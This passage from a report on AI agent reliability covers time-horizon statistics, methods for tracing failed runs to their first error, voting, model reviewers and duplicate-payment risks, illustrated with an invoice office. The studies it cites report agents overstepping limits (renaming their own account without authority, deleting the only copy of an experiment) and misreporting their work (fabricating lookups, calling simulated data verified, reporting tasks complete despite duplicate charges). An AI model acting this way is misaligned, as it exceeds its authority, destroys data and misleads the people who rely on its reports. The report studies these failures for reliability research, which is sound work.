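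With κ = 0.7, the hazard drops by 19% each time the elapsed working time doubles. An agent that had completed the first 20 steps of a long procedure would therefore be less likely to fail in each of the next 20.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if no agent becomes less likely to fail as it works. Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. In every hour of work, the agent has a 10% chance of failing on an easy task and a 50% chance on a hard one.

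| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 12.5% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 0.4% | 22% | 11% |

The last column shows the percentage by which average success drops when tasks are one hour longer. This drop shrinks from 30% to 11%, although the hazard is constant on every task. As tasks get longer, easy tasks account for more of the successes (91% at four hours), so the drop approaches their hazard of 10%. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. He also raised it for the human data, where differences in people's ability could have the same effect.

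Zhao proves that whenever METR's curve has a slope of 1 or less, some mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant hazards reproduces it exactly. Other mixtures reproduce it with hazards that rise during every task. More data of the same kind can't distinguish between these explanations, because they predict the same curve.

The mix of easy and hard tasks also affects the horizon at high reliability. In the example, the 99% horizon is 1.5 minutes for all tasks together but 5.7 minutes for easy tasks alone. An office that can recognise its hard invoices and send them to a clerk may therefore be able to trust its agent with tasks longer than the overall horizon.

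### What repeated runs add

Zhao tests whether the hazard rises or falls by looking at pairs of runs of the same task. In the example above, the probability that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed is the average of 0.9² and 0.5², or 53%. A single two-hour task has the same success rate, because with a constant hazard two separate hours are as risky as two hours in a row.

If the hazard rises during a task, the second hour of a task is riskier than the first hour of a new one. An agent's chance of completing two one-hour tasks then equals its chance of completing a single task shorter than two hours. If the hazard falls, the equivalent single task is longer than two hours.

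Zhao's model gives each task a difficulty Z and a success probability

p = exp(−Z × (t/s)^k),

where k > 1 means a rising hazard. Squaring p doubles the exponent, and multiplying t by 2^(1/k) would double it as well. The probability of two successes at length t therefore equals the probability of one success at length 2^(1/k) × t, whatever the mixture of difficulties. The number 1/k is the distance between the two lengths in doublings. It is 1 for a constant hazard, less than 1 for a rising one and more than 1 for a falling one.

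The next table shows three explanations of a curve with slope 0.8, for tasks at the agent's 50% horizon.

| Hazard during a task | k | One run succeeds | Two runs both succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rises | 2 | 50% | 43% |

Telling these apart requires two runs per task, and many tasks, because the differences are small.

### Zhao's findings

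Zhao applied the test to METR's public records, which contain 41,629 runs from the original suite and 24,008 from the expanded one (some runs are in both). No model's 95% interval for 1/k lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses. The data therefore provide no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model, but they don't rule one out.

For the strongest models, the estimates point towards a rising hazard. On the original suite, GPT-5's estimate was 0.30 doublings, with an interval of 0.12 to 0.54. At that estimate, two successes on a one-hour task are about as likely as one success on a 74-minute task. The next table counts the models with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes whose entire interval was below 1 doubling.

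| Runs compared | Original suite | Expanded suite |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only runs started at different times | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks that people had been timed on | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The result in the last row is a serious weakness, since measured human times should be more trustworthy than estimated ones. Errors in the human times or a different mix of tasks might explain it, but Zhao couldn't identify the cause.

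The calculation also rests on assumptions that the records can't confirm:

- Repeated runs must be independent, given the task. If runs launched together fail because of the same server fault, they agree too often and the hazard seems to rise. Comparing runs started at different times removes only part of this problem.
- The mixture of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Long tasks could easily contain a larger share of hard ones.
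- METR must not have repeated certain tasks more often in a way that depends on both their length and their difficulty.
- Success must follow METR's type of curve. When Zhao dropped this requirement, the intervals became too wide to be useful.
- A two-hour task must behave like the first two hours of a longer one. METR never tests the same task at two lengths, so nobody can check this with its data.

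Without the last assumption, a k above 1 might mean only that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. The result would then reflect how well human time measures difficulty and would be little evidence of what happens during a run. METR's records are not enough to tell which reading is correct. Hou and colleagues varied the length of the same task and found a rising error rate, but their tasks were short, mechanical and done without tools.

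AI assistants did much of Zhao's derivation and wrote the code, and Zhao reports having checked the proofs and results. The central argument about pairs of runs is short enough for a reader to check by hand, but other researchers need to reproduce the estimates. Zhao suggests stopping the same task at several points and repeating each version. An office could do this by grading its agent after 10, 20 and 40 steps of processing one invoice.

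### Longer horizons without more consistency

Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons doubled about as fast as 50% horizons, every 204 days compared with every 207. The Princeton researchers found that reliability had improved only slightly over two years. Both can be true, because an 80% horizon doesn't require an agent to succeed in 80% of runs on each task. The agent might succeed every time on 80% of tasks of that length and fail every time on the rest.

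Suppose a test has three tasks, which take a person 15 minutes, one hour and four hours. The older agent's success rates on them are 100%, 50% and 0%, and the newer agent's are 100%, 100% and 50%.

| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Average success | 50% | 83% |
| Tasks with unpredictable results | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Outcome consistency, average of (2p − 1)² | 0.67 | 0.67 |

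The 80% horizon also grows, from between 15 minutes and an hour to between one and four hours. The agent is now as inconsistent on four-hour tasks as it was on one-hour tasks. An office that keeps giving it one-hour tasks gets more reliable results, but one that switches to four-hour tasks has the same uncertainty as before, with more work at stake in each run.

Many tasks in METR's own data have predictable results. METR reports that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Zhao also cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría, which found that the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding on all four runs was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With a slope of 1, it would be about five times shorter if length alone determined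 an agent's chance of success, so something other than length must decide many of the results.

### What human time leaves out

Task length doesn't account for how messy the work is. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 properties of real work, such as a changing environment, a limited resource or a mistake that can't be undone. The average task had about 3 of these properties and none had more than 8, while writing a good research paper would have between 9 and 15. Each additional property lowered success by about 8 percentage points compared with what the task's length predicted. Success improved at a similar pace on messy and less messy tasks, so messiness seems to have delayed progress without stopping it.

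Agents also had trouble when they got no feedback on whether they were right. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function, with a penalty for each test of a guess. An invoice agent may likewise get no warning when it accepts a wrong goods receipt. A single mistake in METR's tasks also seldom has consequences as severe as paying a forger would.

How long a task takes a human also depends on who does it. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fit the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. An invoice that an experienced clerk handles in ten minutes could therefore count as a task of one to three hours on METR's scale, because the agent lacks the clerk's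 knowledge of the suppliers.

Another feature of the method makes horizons look too short. METR counts only successful attempts towards the human time, and about half the attempts at the longer tasks failed. The people who failed might have needed much longer to finish, so some of the long tasks probably take longer than their labelled times.

Figures from OpenAI's own research work give a much lower horizon than METR's latest results. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives a success rate of 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, up from 13%. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in real work, and that the gap is growing.

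The comparison is evidence against reading a one-week horizon as a week of ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong. If OpenAI's hours are those of researchers who know the project, three hours of their work could equal 15 to 54 hours for a contractor. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have started giving agents different tasks as the models improved.

Success rates differed more between kinds of work than between task lengths, so knowing only how long a task takes would not reveal some large differences in reliability. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

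## Tracing a failed run to its first error

An office can use success rates and time horizons to see how often its agent fails, but not to find out what to change. For that, someone has to read the record of a failed run and work back from the bad result to the mistake that led to it. The last action before the failure often only reveals a mistake made earlier.

### Working back from the symptom

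For each failed run, Wang and colleagues record where the error began, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it, who noticed it, and which controls could have caught it. An office can follow a similar method. It can define what success required, find the visible symptom, trace the false belief or wrong decision back to where it entered, list the evidence against it, and ask which check could have caught it.

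Their worked example is the run mentioned earlier in which an agent renamed its own account to "Alex Turner". Success required a running server and a copy of a code repository. The agent had to ask Alex for the repository's location through the company chat and stay within its authority, which didn't include changing the user directory.

The visible symptom is the waiting, which filled the last 81 turns of a 22-minute run.

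The agent was waiting because it believed it had asked Alex, but it had messaged a different colleague. Earlier, while logged in as an administrator, it had renamed its account instead of searching the directory for Alex. Wang and colleagues treat the decision to rename the account as the origin of the failure.

That choice is debatable, because their description doesn't show that the renaming led to the misdirected message. An agent that renamed nothing but wrote to the wrong person would have waited just as long. An office tracing a similar run could record two errors, the unauthorised change and the wrong recipient, because correcting one might not correct the other.

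Two of the agent's observations contained evidence against its belief, but the agent never reacted. The long silence was also a reason to look at the message again.

In this run, a permission rule could have blocked the renaming, and comparing the recipient with the name in the task could have stopped the message. A limit on waiting would have ended the run sooner, but the agent still wouldn't have found Alex. Restarting the agent from an earlier point wouldn't have restored the account's name, because that change was in the chat system.

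An agent's own explanation of why it failed is weak evidence. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran more than 84,000 games in which agents could take a small reward at once or wait for a larger one. Letting agents see one another's choices had almost no effect on how often they took the small reward, but it changed the reasons they gave. Fewer of them mentioned fatigue, and some cited the other agents. An office should check any reason an agent gives against the record of what it did.

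### One label, several causes

A quicker approach is to label the symptom. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces MAST, a set of 14 labels for failures in systems where several agents share a task. The labels fall into three groups: flaws in the system's design, such as repeating steps or not knowing when to stop; misalignment between agents, such as withholding information; and verification problems, such as finishing too early or checking incorrectly. The researchers developed the labels from 150 records and published more than 1,600 labelled records from seven kinds of system.

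These labels help count failures and compare systems, but they don't identify causes. In a study by Wang and colleagues, a language model labeled 44 failed runs "incorrect verification" and traced each failure to its origin. The table lists these origins and gives an equivalent of each for an invoice agent that wrongly confirms that all 200 air filters have arrived.

| Where the error began | Runs | Equivalent in the invoice office |
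|---|---|---|
| Wrong decision | 16 | The agent saw that 120 filters had arrived but decided that only the order mattered |
| Fabrication | 16 | The agent never opened the goods receipt and wrote "200 received" |
| Faulty handoff | 6 | Another agent passed on the receipt for a different order |
| Misread observation | 4 | The agent opened the right receipt and read 120 as 200 |
| Defective brief | 2 | The instructions named the wrong receipt |

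The office would see the same false confirmation in all five cases. Requiring a source for every quantity would catch the fabrication but not the wrong decision. A second reading of the receipt would catch the misreading, but it wouldn't help if the receipt itself was the wrong one. The counts are rough because the same language model assigned both the labels and the origins, but the repairs differ regardless.

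### The decisive step

Another approach is to identify the agent and the step responsible for the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) does this for 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems, in a collection called Who&When. The tasks were questions that required research, often on the web. Software generated 126 of the systems. The other was Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs four agents that browse the web, read files, write code and run commands.

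Let Z(τ) = 1 if the run τ failed and 0 if it succeeded. Suppose that agent i made a mistake at step t. Replace its action with a correct one, adjust the later actions accordingly, and call the result τ′. The mistake is decisive if

Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0.

If several mistakes meet this condition, the earliest counts. Zhang and colleagues had three experts read the records and judge what would have happened with the corrected actions, rather than rerunning the systems. The experts worked for 84 hours in total, or about half an hour per run, and each was unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

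Language models did much worse at the time. Using whichever method worked better for each question, GPT-4o found the responsible agent in 53.5% of cases on average but the decisive step in only 14.2%, compared with about 12% for picking a step at random. These models are old, so the result doesn't show how well current ones would do.

The decisive step and the origin of an error can differ. Wang and colleagues compared the two in 88 of these runs and found that they were the same step in 40. In 37, the origin they identified came earlier, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained a false assumption that the decisive step only acted on. An office might similarly blame the payment of an invoice when the mistake was in a note the agent had written much earlier.

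In the other 11 runs, they placed the origin later than the experts did, mostly because the agents had repaired the mistake the experts chose and then failed because of a different one. The definition may contribute to this, because if adjusting the later actions means making them all correct, the first mistake in a run can count as decisive even when the agents repaired it.

### What 95 failed runs contained

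Wang and colleagues studied those 88 runs from Who&When and seven from the MAST collection. In the 88 Who&When runs, the error that led to failure occurred at a median of 18% of the way through. Across all 95, 42% of these errors were wrong decisions made with adequate information, and 26% were fabrications, such as reporting a lookup that the agent never performed. Most of the rest were misread observations and faults in tools, instructions or handoffs.

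The share of errors that are fabrications depends heavily on the system. The automatically generated teams produced 23 of the 25 fabrications, and Magentic-One produced the other two. The overall figure of a quarter is therefore not a reliable estimate for an office's own agent.

In 68 runs (72%), the record contained evidence contradicting the error before the run failed. Agents ignored it in 60 of those runs (88%). In 41 they never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent that was supposed to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

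Agents or tools flagged a problem in 29 runs. Agents responded to the error in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed it and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief, so the agent soon got stuck again.

The last finding follows largely from how Wang and colleagues chose their cases. They studied only failed runs and traced errors whose consequences reached the failure, which excluded any error that an agent had fully removed. They also had no successful runs for comparison, and agents may ignore contradicting evidence in those too.

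The errors also appear early partly because the method selects the earliest error that contributed to the failure. If a run contained three such errors at random points, the median position of the earliest would be 21% of the way through. Long, pointless endings lower this percentage further. In the Alex Turner run, everything that mattered happened in roughly the first 17 of 98 actions. If the harness had stopped the agent after five turns of waiting, those actions would have made up about three quarters of the run.

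Claude did all the annotation, and no people re-annotated a sample of it. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that language models judging the same failure could disagree about its cause. Those judges saw only the final response and the correct answer, whereas Claude read the whole record and had to point to specific steps. Wang and colleagues expect that a human check could change some of the error-type labels.

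In most of the runs, older systems answered questions, and almost none of the runs changed anything outside the agents' own workspace. So they provide little evidence about failures such as sending a payment to the wrong account.

Wang and colleagues also assessed which controls could have addressed each error. By their assessment, an independent judge that reads the unused evidence could have done so in 74% of runs, a fixed statement of the task's requirements in 67%, and a fresh check of the agent's beliefs against its surroundings in 43%. They did not test these judgments by rerunning the agents with the controls in place. In 56 runs, for instance, they judged that returning the agent to an earlier point would only have repeated the fault, which lay in its plan, its instructions or its rule for stopping. A rerun could have tested this, since an agent that wrote a bad plan once might write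 a better one the next time.

### Early errors in coding tasks

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a larger study with more human checking, also found that errors begin early. It examined 1,794 runs of coding agents, of which 1,184 failed. The runs covered 89 tasks and used seven models from 2025 or earlier in three harnesses. Claude drafted the annotations, but two people reviewed each failed run and settled every label.

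Three points were marked in each failed run. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, the point after which the agent never recovered came at about step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. The median failed run had 27 steps.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository failed without an error message. The agent assumed the command had worked and built the whole site in the wrong folder. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and was told that the folder wasn't a repository. Someone who read only that message might suspect the save command, but the failure began with the agent's false assumption at step 2.

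Zhao and colleagues call a failure "locked in" when the agent never recovers from it, but recovery may still have been possible. After the message at step 23, an agent could presumably have moved the finished pages into the repository.

In 57.9% of the failed runs, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misinterpreted it. A lack of knowledge or ability caused 32.8%, and obstacles in the environment caused most of the rest. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption. For example, an agent read that the program "sudo" was missing and concluded that it had no permission to create a folder. Wang and colleagues found a broadly similar pattern of wrong decisions in question answering.

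This study also included successful runs, 71% of which contained at least one error from which the agent recovered. Error signals appeared in similar shares of successful and failed runs. Agents responded to at least one signal before the point of no recovery in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones. The comparison isn't quite fair, because in many failed runs the first signal came after that point. It still suggests that repairing errors matters at least as much as avoiding them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly found that failures to repair, verify and agree mattered more than isolated first errors in 3,211 failed runs.

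Zhao and colleagues also report fabrication in 26% of failed runs, but they count cases where agents invented evidence of success, and 84% of these began only after the run was beyond recovery. Wang and colleagues count fabrications that started the failure. An office that finds a false report at the end of a run should therefore check the earlier steps too, because the first error may be there.

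Evidence that looks obvious afterwards can be hard to recognise during the run. Zhao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read partial records of runs and judge whether each run was already past recovery. It identified 18.2% of the runs that were when given only the task's name, and 28.8% when also given the requirements. For failures caused by an ignored requirement, adding the requirements raised the share from 3% to 22%. These results are a good reason to establish what success required before reading the record.

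### Comparing a failure with a success

*Capable but Unreliable* compares successful and failed runs by the same model on the same task, which avoids blaming a failure on a step that successful runs also contain. In the Toolathlon benchmark, 22 models each attempted 108 tasks three times. In 515 model-task pairs (22.5% of the total), the model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others, and the study could analyse 488 of these pairs.

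For each task, the study lists the tools C that more than half of the successful runs used, leaving out models from the same family as the one under study. If a run used the set of tools T, its similarity to the usual path is

|T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|.

Successful runs scored 0.060 higher on average than failed ones. Their tools didn't differ measurably in the first half of the run, and the difference became clear only from about three quarters of the way through. The study concludes that agents drift into failure and that no single early mistake decides the outcome.

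This may still be consistent with the early errors that Wang, Zhao and their colleagues found, because the measure records only the names of tools. An invoice agent that reads 120 filters as 200 at step 5 may use the right tools until it approves the payment. The agent in the wrong folder also ran ordinary commands for 20 steps. An early false belief could therefore leave the agent's choice of tools unchanged until late in the run. Gradual drift is also possible, especially if errors make further errors more likely, as in self-conditioning.

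A difference of 0.060 also corresponds to a difference of only about 5 percentage points in success rate, so the choice of tools explains a small part of why some runs succeed and others fail. The study estimates that restarting the third of runs furthest from the usual path would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This calculation assumes that the new runs would keep to the usual tools as well as successful runs do.

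An office can use the same comparison to test its own diagnosis. If it blames a failed invoice on the agent's reading of the goods receipt, it can rerun the invoice several times with payments switched off. If some runs succeed after reading the receipt the same way, the office has probably blamed the wrong step. If every run fails, the office has no successful run to compare with and has to rely on the record alone.

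### Failures caused by the harness

Sometimes no agent made the final mistake. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs in Who&When, the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator, which crashed the orchestrator. In 25 of those runs, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. Wang and colleagues found this with a text search of all 184 records, so the result doesn't depend on Claude's annotation.

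The experts blamed the orchestrator for four of these 25 failures and another agent, usually the one browsing the web, for the other 21. They may be right, because an agent may have made a serious mistake before the crash. But we can't tell from the records whether the agents would have corrected that mistake if the run had continued.

Zhao and colleagues excluded runs that ended abnormally or never finished, which made up 1,197 of 5,040 possible runs (24%). These runs failed mainly because of the infrastructure or the harness. Excluding them makes sense in a study of how agents behave, but for an office that uses an agent to pay invoices, a software crash still leaves the invoice unpaid.

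The office therefore needs both the agent's record and the harness's log, including the log's error messages, time-outs and whatever set the final status. If the connection to the accounting system drops during the bank account check and the harness marks the invoice as processed, the agent's record may stop there. Rewriting the agent's instructions wouldn't prevent this from happening again.

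## Checks, voting and recovery during a run

Tracing a failure can help the office handle the next invoice better, but it won't bring back a payment already sent. To catch errors earlier, the office can have the model answer each step several times and take a vote, or check the agent's work before it continues. The office also needs a safe way to recover when a step fails.

### A million steps without an error

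In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to solve a Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks. Their system, MAKER, ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering, and got all 1,048,575 moves right.

Each call gives the model the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. The software repeats the call until one answer is k votes ahead of every other, then passes the winning position to the next step. It throws away answers that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because a model tends to produce both when its reasoning has gone wrong.

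Let p be the chance that a single vote is right, and suppose that only one wrong answer competes with the right one, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every vote. The wrong answer wins the swapped sequence, which has probability p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second. Since this ratio is the same for every such pair, it is also the ratio of the two answers' overall chances of winning. Those chances add up to 1, so the right answer wins with probability

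1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Raising this to the power of the number of steps gives the chance of a perfect run. The table assumes p = 0.99.

| Lead required, k | Wrong answer wins a step | Perfect 40-step invoice | Perfect 20-disk puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 1 in 100 | 67% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 99.6% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,000 | 99.996% | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | almost 100% | 99% |

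If an answer must lead by k votes to be accepted, and each vote is correct with probability p, a step needs about k/(2p − 1) votes on average. Requiring a lead of two instead of one therefore roughly doubles the number of calls. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. GPT-4.1 mini's error rate was closer to one in a thousand, so Meyerson and colleagues needed a lead of only three, but the run still took more than three million calls.

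### Where voting stops working

Meyerson and colleagues gave the model the strategy and had already divided the puzzle into moves. Most of the unclear steps in the invoice procedure aren't laid out this way. Voting also helps only if the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one. If a model misreads "small differences may be accepted" 60% of the time, a vote with k = 3 picks the right reading only 23% of the time, compared with 40% if the office asks once.

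The software must also determine whether two answers agree. It can check disk moves, amounts and account numbers for an exact match. Two emails asking a supplier about a partial delivery will rarely match word for word, so something would have to judge whether they mean the same thing, and that judgement can be wrong.

Finally, the formula assumes that errors are independent. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move went wrong in both of two separate runs. But in the full puzzle, the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independence would predict, especially when the software repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them. One move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had nearly always made the same mistake on even one of the million moves, voting would have failed to correct it, however large a lead was required.

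Votes on an invoice can all be wrong because of an error in the data. If the warehouse entered 120 filters as 200, every vote will be for 200.

### Three models instead of one

Different models may make different mistakes. In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read saved pages from the European Chemicals Agency and list the hazard codes for nine substances. The models were GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model. Each model read each page ten times, and software kept the codes that a majority reported.

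Seven of the substances had more than one code. On these, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini made 7 in 69, and Qwen made 30 in 70. The vote was wrong once in 70 runs, so it protected against the weaker models' mistakes but did no better than GPT-5-mini alone. An office should compare a vote with its best single model, since it would otherwise use that model.

The vote was wrong only once, because a call to Gemini failed. The two remaining models then had to agree, and one of them omitted a code. Voting software can thus add failures. Tunctürk and colleagues calculate that if the software failed 5% of the time, voting would lose most of its advantage over Gemini alone.

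Their method also allows for shared errors by assuming that some fraction of the best model's failures have a cause that makes all three models fail at once, and that the rest are independent. They had to assume a value for this fraction because no two models failed on the same run, and the failures came from too few substances to show whether that was chance. The next table applies their formula to three equally good models that each misread 10% of goods receipts.

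| Share of failures with a common cause | Majority is wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.8% |
| All | 10% |

When models share half their failures, adding two extra models removes less than half of the errors. Three copies of one model may do even worse. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so a company can't multiply their separate failure rates to find the chance that all of them fail.

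### Tests and hidden failures

Instead of comparing several answers, the office can compare one answer with something outside the model.

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Test written in advance | The payment exceeds the order | Any fault that nobody wrote a test for |
| Reading the records again | The agent reported a booking that isn't in the ledger | A wrong record, such as 120 filters entered as 200 |
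| Another model as reviewer | The agent ignored a note on the delivery | Errors it shares with the agent |

Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) provide evidence on tests and reviewers in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*. The TRAVERSE collection mentioned earlier comes from this study, and its runs cover code repairs, work in a computer terminal and biological data analysis. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements.

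When no error message appeared, agents noticed their first mistake only about one time in seven. Coding agents missed their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. Terminal agents usually noticed theirs but solved the task only 19% of the time. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because in coding a failing test exposes a mistake and a passing test confirms the repair. They call this comparison preliminary, and the terminal tasks may have been harder to complete after a mistake.

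Most failures were hard to see from the last step, which looked correct in 84% of the failed coding and terminal runs. A run could also pass its final test despite causing damage. One agent ran out of disk space, deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment to make room, and still passed. An audit found 65 unsafe actions across the runs. Three quarters of them were irreversible, and a keyword search missed 77%. Similarly, a test of the finished invoice would not reveal that the agent had deleted a supplier record along the way.

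### Reading the records again

A state check inspects the system that the agent was supposed to change, rather than relying on the agent's report. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, built such a check into software around the tools. In one task, recording an invoice, the check confirms that the row exists and has the right invoice number and amount, because a write that stopped halfway can leave a row with fields missing.

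The check can return true, false or unknown. It needs "unknown" because some systems show a change only after a delay, so a missing row may appear a minute later. In simulated tests with one model, Gemini Flash-Lite, the software significantly reduced duplicate actions without much effect on task success. But someone has to define the right end state for every kind of action, so an office would do well to start with payments and changes to supplier records.

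### A model as reviewer

A reviewing model needs no such definitions, but it may not be very accurate. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to read complete runs, decide whether each run contained an error and, if so, find the first error. The table shows four of the models. The last column is calculated from the published results.

| Reviewer | Finds first mistake, coding | Finds first mistake, terminal | Failed coding runs flagged | Correct coding runs flagged |
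|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 30% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 32% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 32% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 25% | 32% | 17% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that detecting a failure is much easier than locating it, but their scores support this less strongly than they claim. The best detection score for coding was 69.9%, on a measure that combines precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1. A reviewer that flagged every run as a failure would have scored 67.5%, because about half the runs had failed. For terminal work, the best score was 88.2%, and flagging every run would have scored 85.7%.

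False alarms would be a bigger problem in an office where most invoices are right. If 20 of 1,000 invoices were wrong and the reviewer had GPT-5.5's error rates from the coding runs, it would flag about 16 of the wrong invoices and 540 of the right ones. Newer models may do better, and invoices may be easier to review than code, but the office should measure how often a reviewer misses errors and how often it raises false alarms before relying on it.

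A better reviewer still can't supply missing facts. If the agent and the reviewer both see a receipt for 200 filters, the reviewer's approval adds no information about how many arrived. Pan and colleagues cite a mathematical result showing that a chain of agents that receives no new evidence can do worse than one ideal decision-maker with the same information. Real models aren't ideal, so a second one can catch an arithmetic error or a line the first one overlooked. But it would need new evidence, such as the driver's delivery note, to catch the warehouse's mistake.

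### Choosing among finished runs

Rahman and colleagues also trained a small reviewer, Scout, on their labelled runs. Its training reward was the share of correct steps it left alone multiplied by the share of wrong steps it caught, so approving every step of a failed run earned no credit for those steps. They then gave Scout several finished attempts at each task and kept the one it rated highest.

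| Test | One attempt | Best attempt according to Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 81.8% | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (code repairs) | 75.6% | 78.0% |
| BixBench (biology) | 50.1% | 53.2% |

In the first two rows, Claude Opus 4.6 made the single attempt. On code repairs, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8% in one attempt, so Scout's advantage over it was only 1.2 points. The gain on Terminal-Bench is larger but amounts to seven or eight of 89 tasks.

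Scout chose among finished runs, and the study didn't test whether it could stop a bad run in progress. The invoice office could copy the method by having the agent prepare several complete drafts with payments switched off, then sending only the best one. This multiplies the cost by the number of drafts and helps only if at least one draft is right.

### How a retry pays twice

Suppose the agent asks the bank to pay a supplier €2,436. The bank makes the payment, but the connection drops before its reply arrives, and the agent sees only a time-out. If the agent tries again, the bank pays the supplier twice. But the agent would see the same time-out if its request had never reached the bank, so giving up could leave the invoice unpaid.

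*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine recent models on tasks such as billing customers and sending emails, in 25,930 runs with simulated services. The software recorded everything the services actually did. A double charge counted as a duplicate even if it was later refunded. The table gives results for the six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

| What happened to the request | What the agent saw | Runs with a duplicate |
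|---|---|---|
| The service carried it out, but the reply was lost | Time-out | 0.5% |
| The service carried it out but reported an error | Server error | 8% |
| It was delayed and took effect 90 seconds later | Time-out | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | Success | 74% |

Strong models handled lost replies well because they checked the records before trying again. This check failed when a request was delayed, because they found no record of the payment and sent it again before the first request arrived. Agents reported the task as complete in 90% of the runs that contained a duplicate.

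Li proves that checking whether a payment has appeared can't guarantee that each supplier is paid exactly once, unless the delay has a known limit. To make sure every supplier is paid, an agent must eventually resend any payment that hasn't appeared. If the first request arrives after that, the supplier is paid twice. Waiting two minutes worked in 99% of runs when the delay was always 90 seconds, but waiting an hour worked in only 84% when delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours.

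Agents caused fewer duplicates when they couldn't look up an action's result, because they usually asked the simulated human operator instead. Without a lookup, they caused duplicates in 13% of runs with a fault, compared with about 30% for similar actions whose results they could look up. As in the earlier tests, the operator always knew the answer.

### Keys and rewritten requests

The usual protection against duplicates is an idempotency key, a label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out the request once, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the original result. When Li made every service accept keys and changed nothing else, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Retries that reused the original key never caused a duplicate.

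An ordinary program can easily repeat a request exactly, but an agent often rewrites it from scratch. Its first payment request might have the reference "Air filters, invoice 4711" and its retry "INV-4711, 200 filters". Software that compares whole requests, or calculates a key from the whole text, will treat these as two different payments. Mansoor and colleagues' method calculates the key partly from the request's content and the time, so a reworded or late retry would presumably get a new one. In Li's tests, agents made up a new key for a retry only twice, for example by adding "-retry1" to the old one, and both retries caused duplicates.

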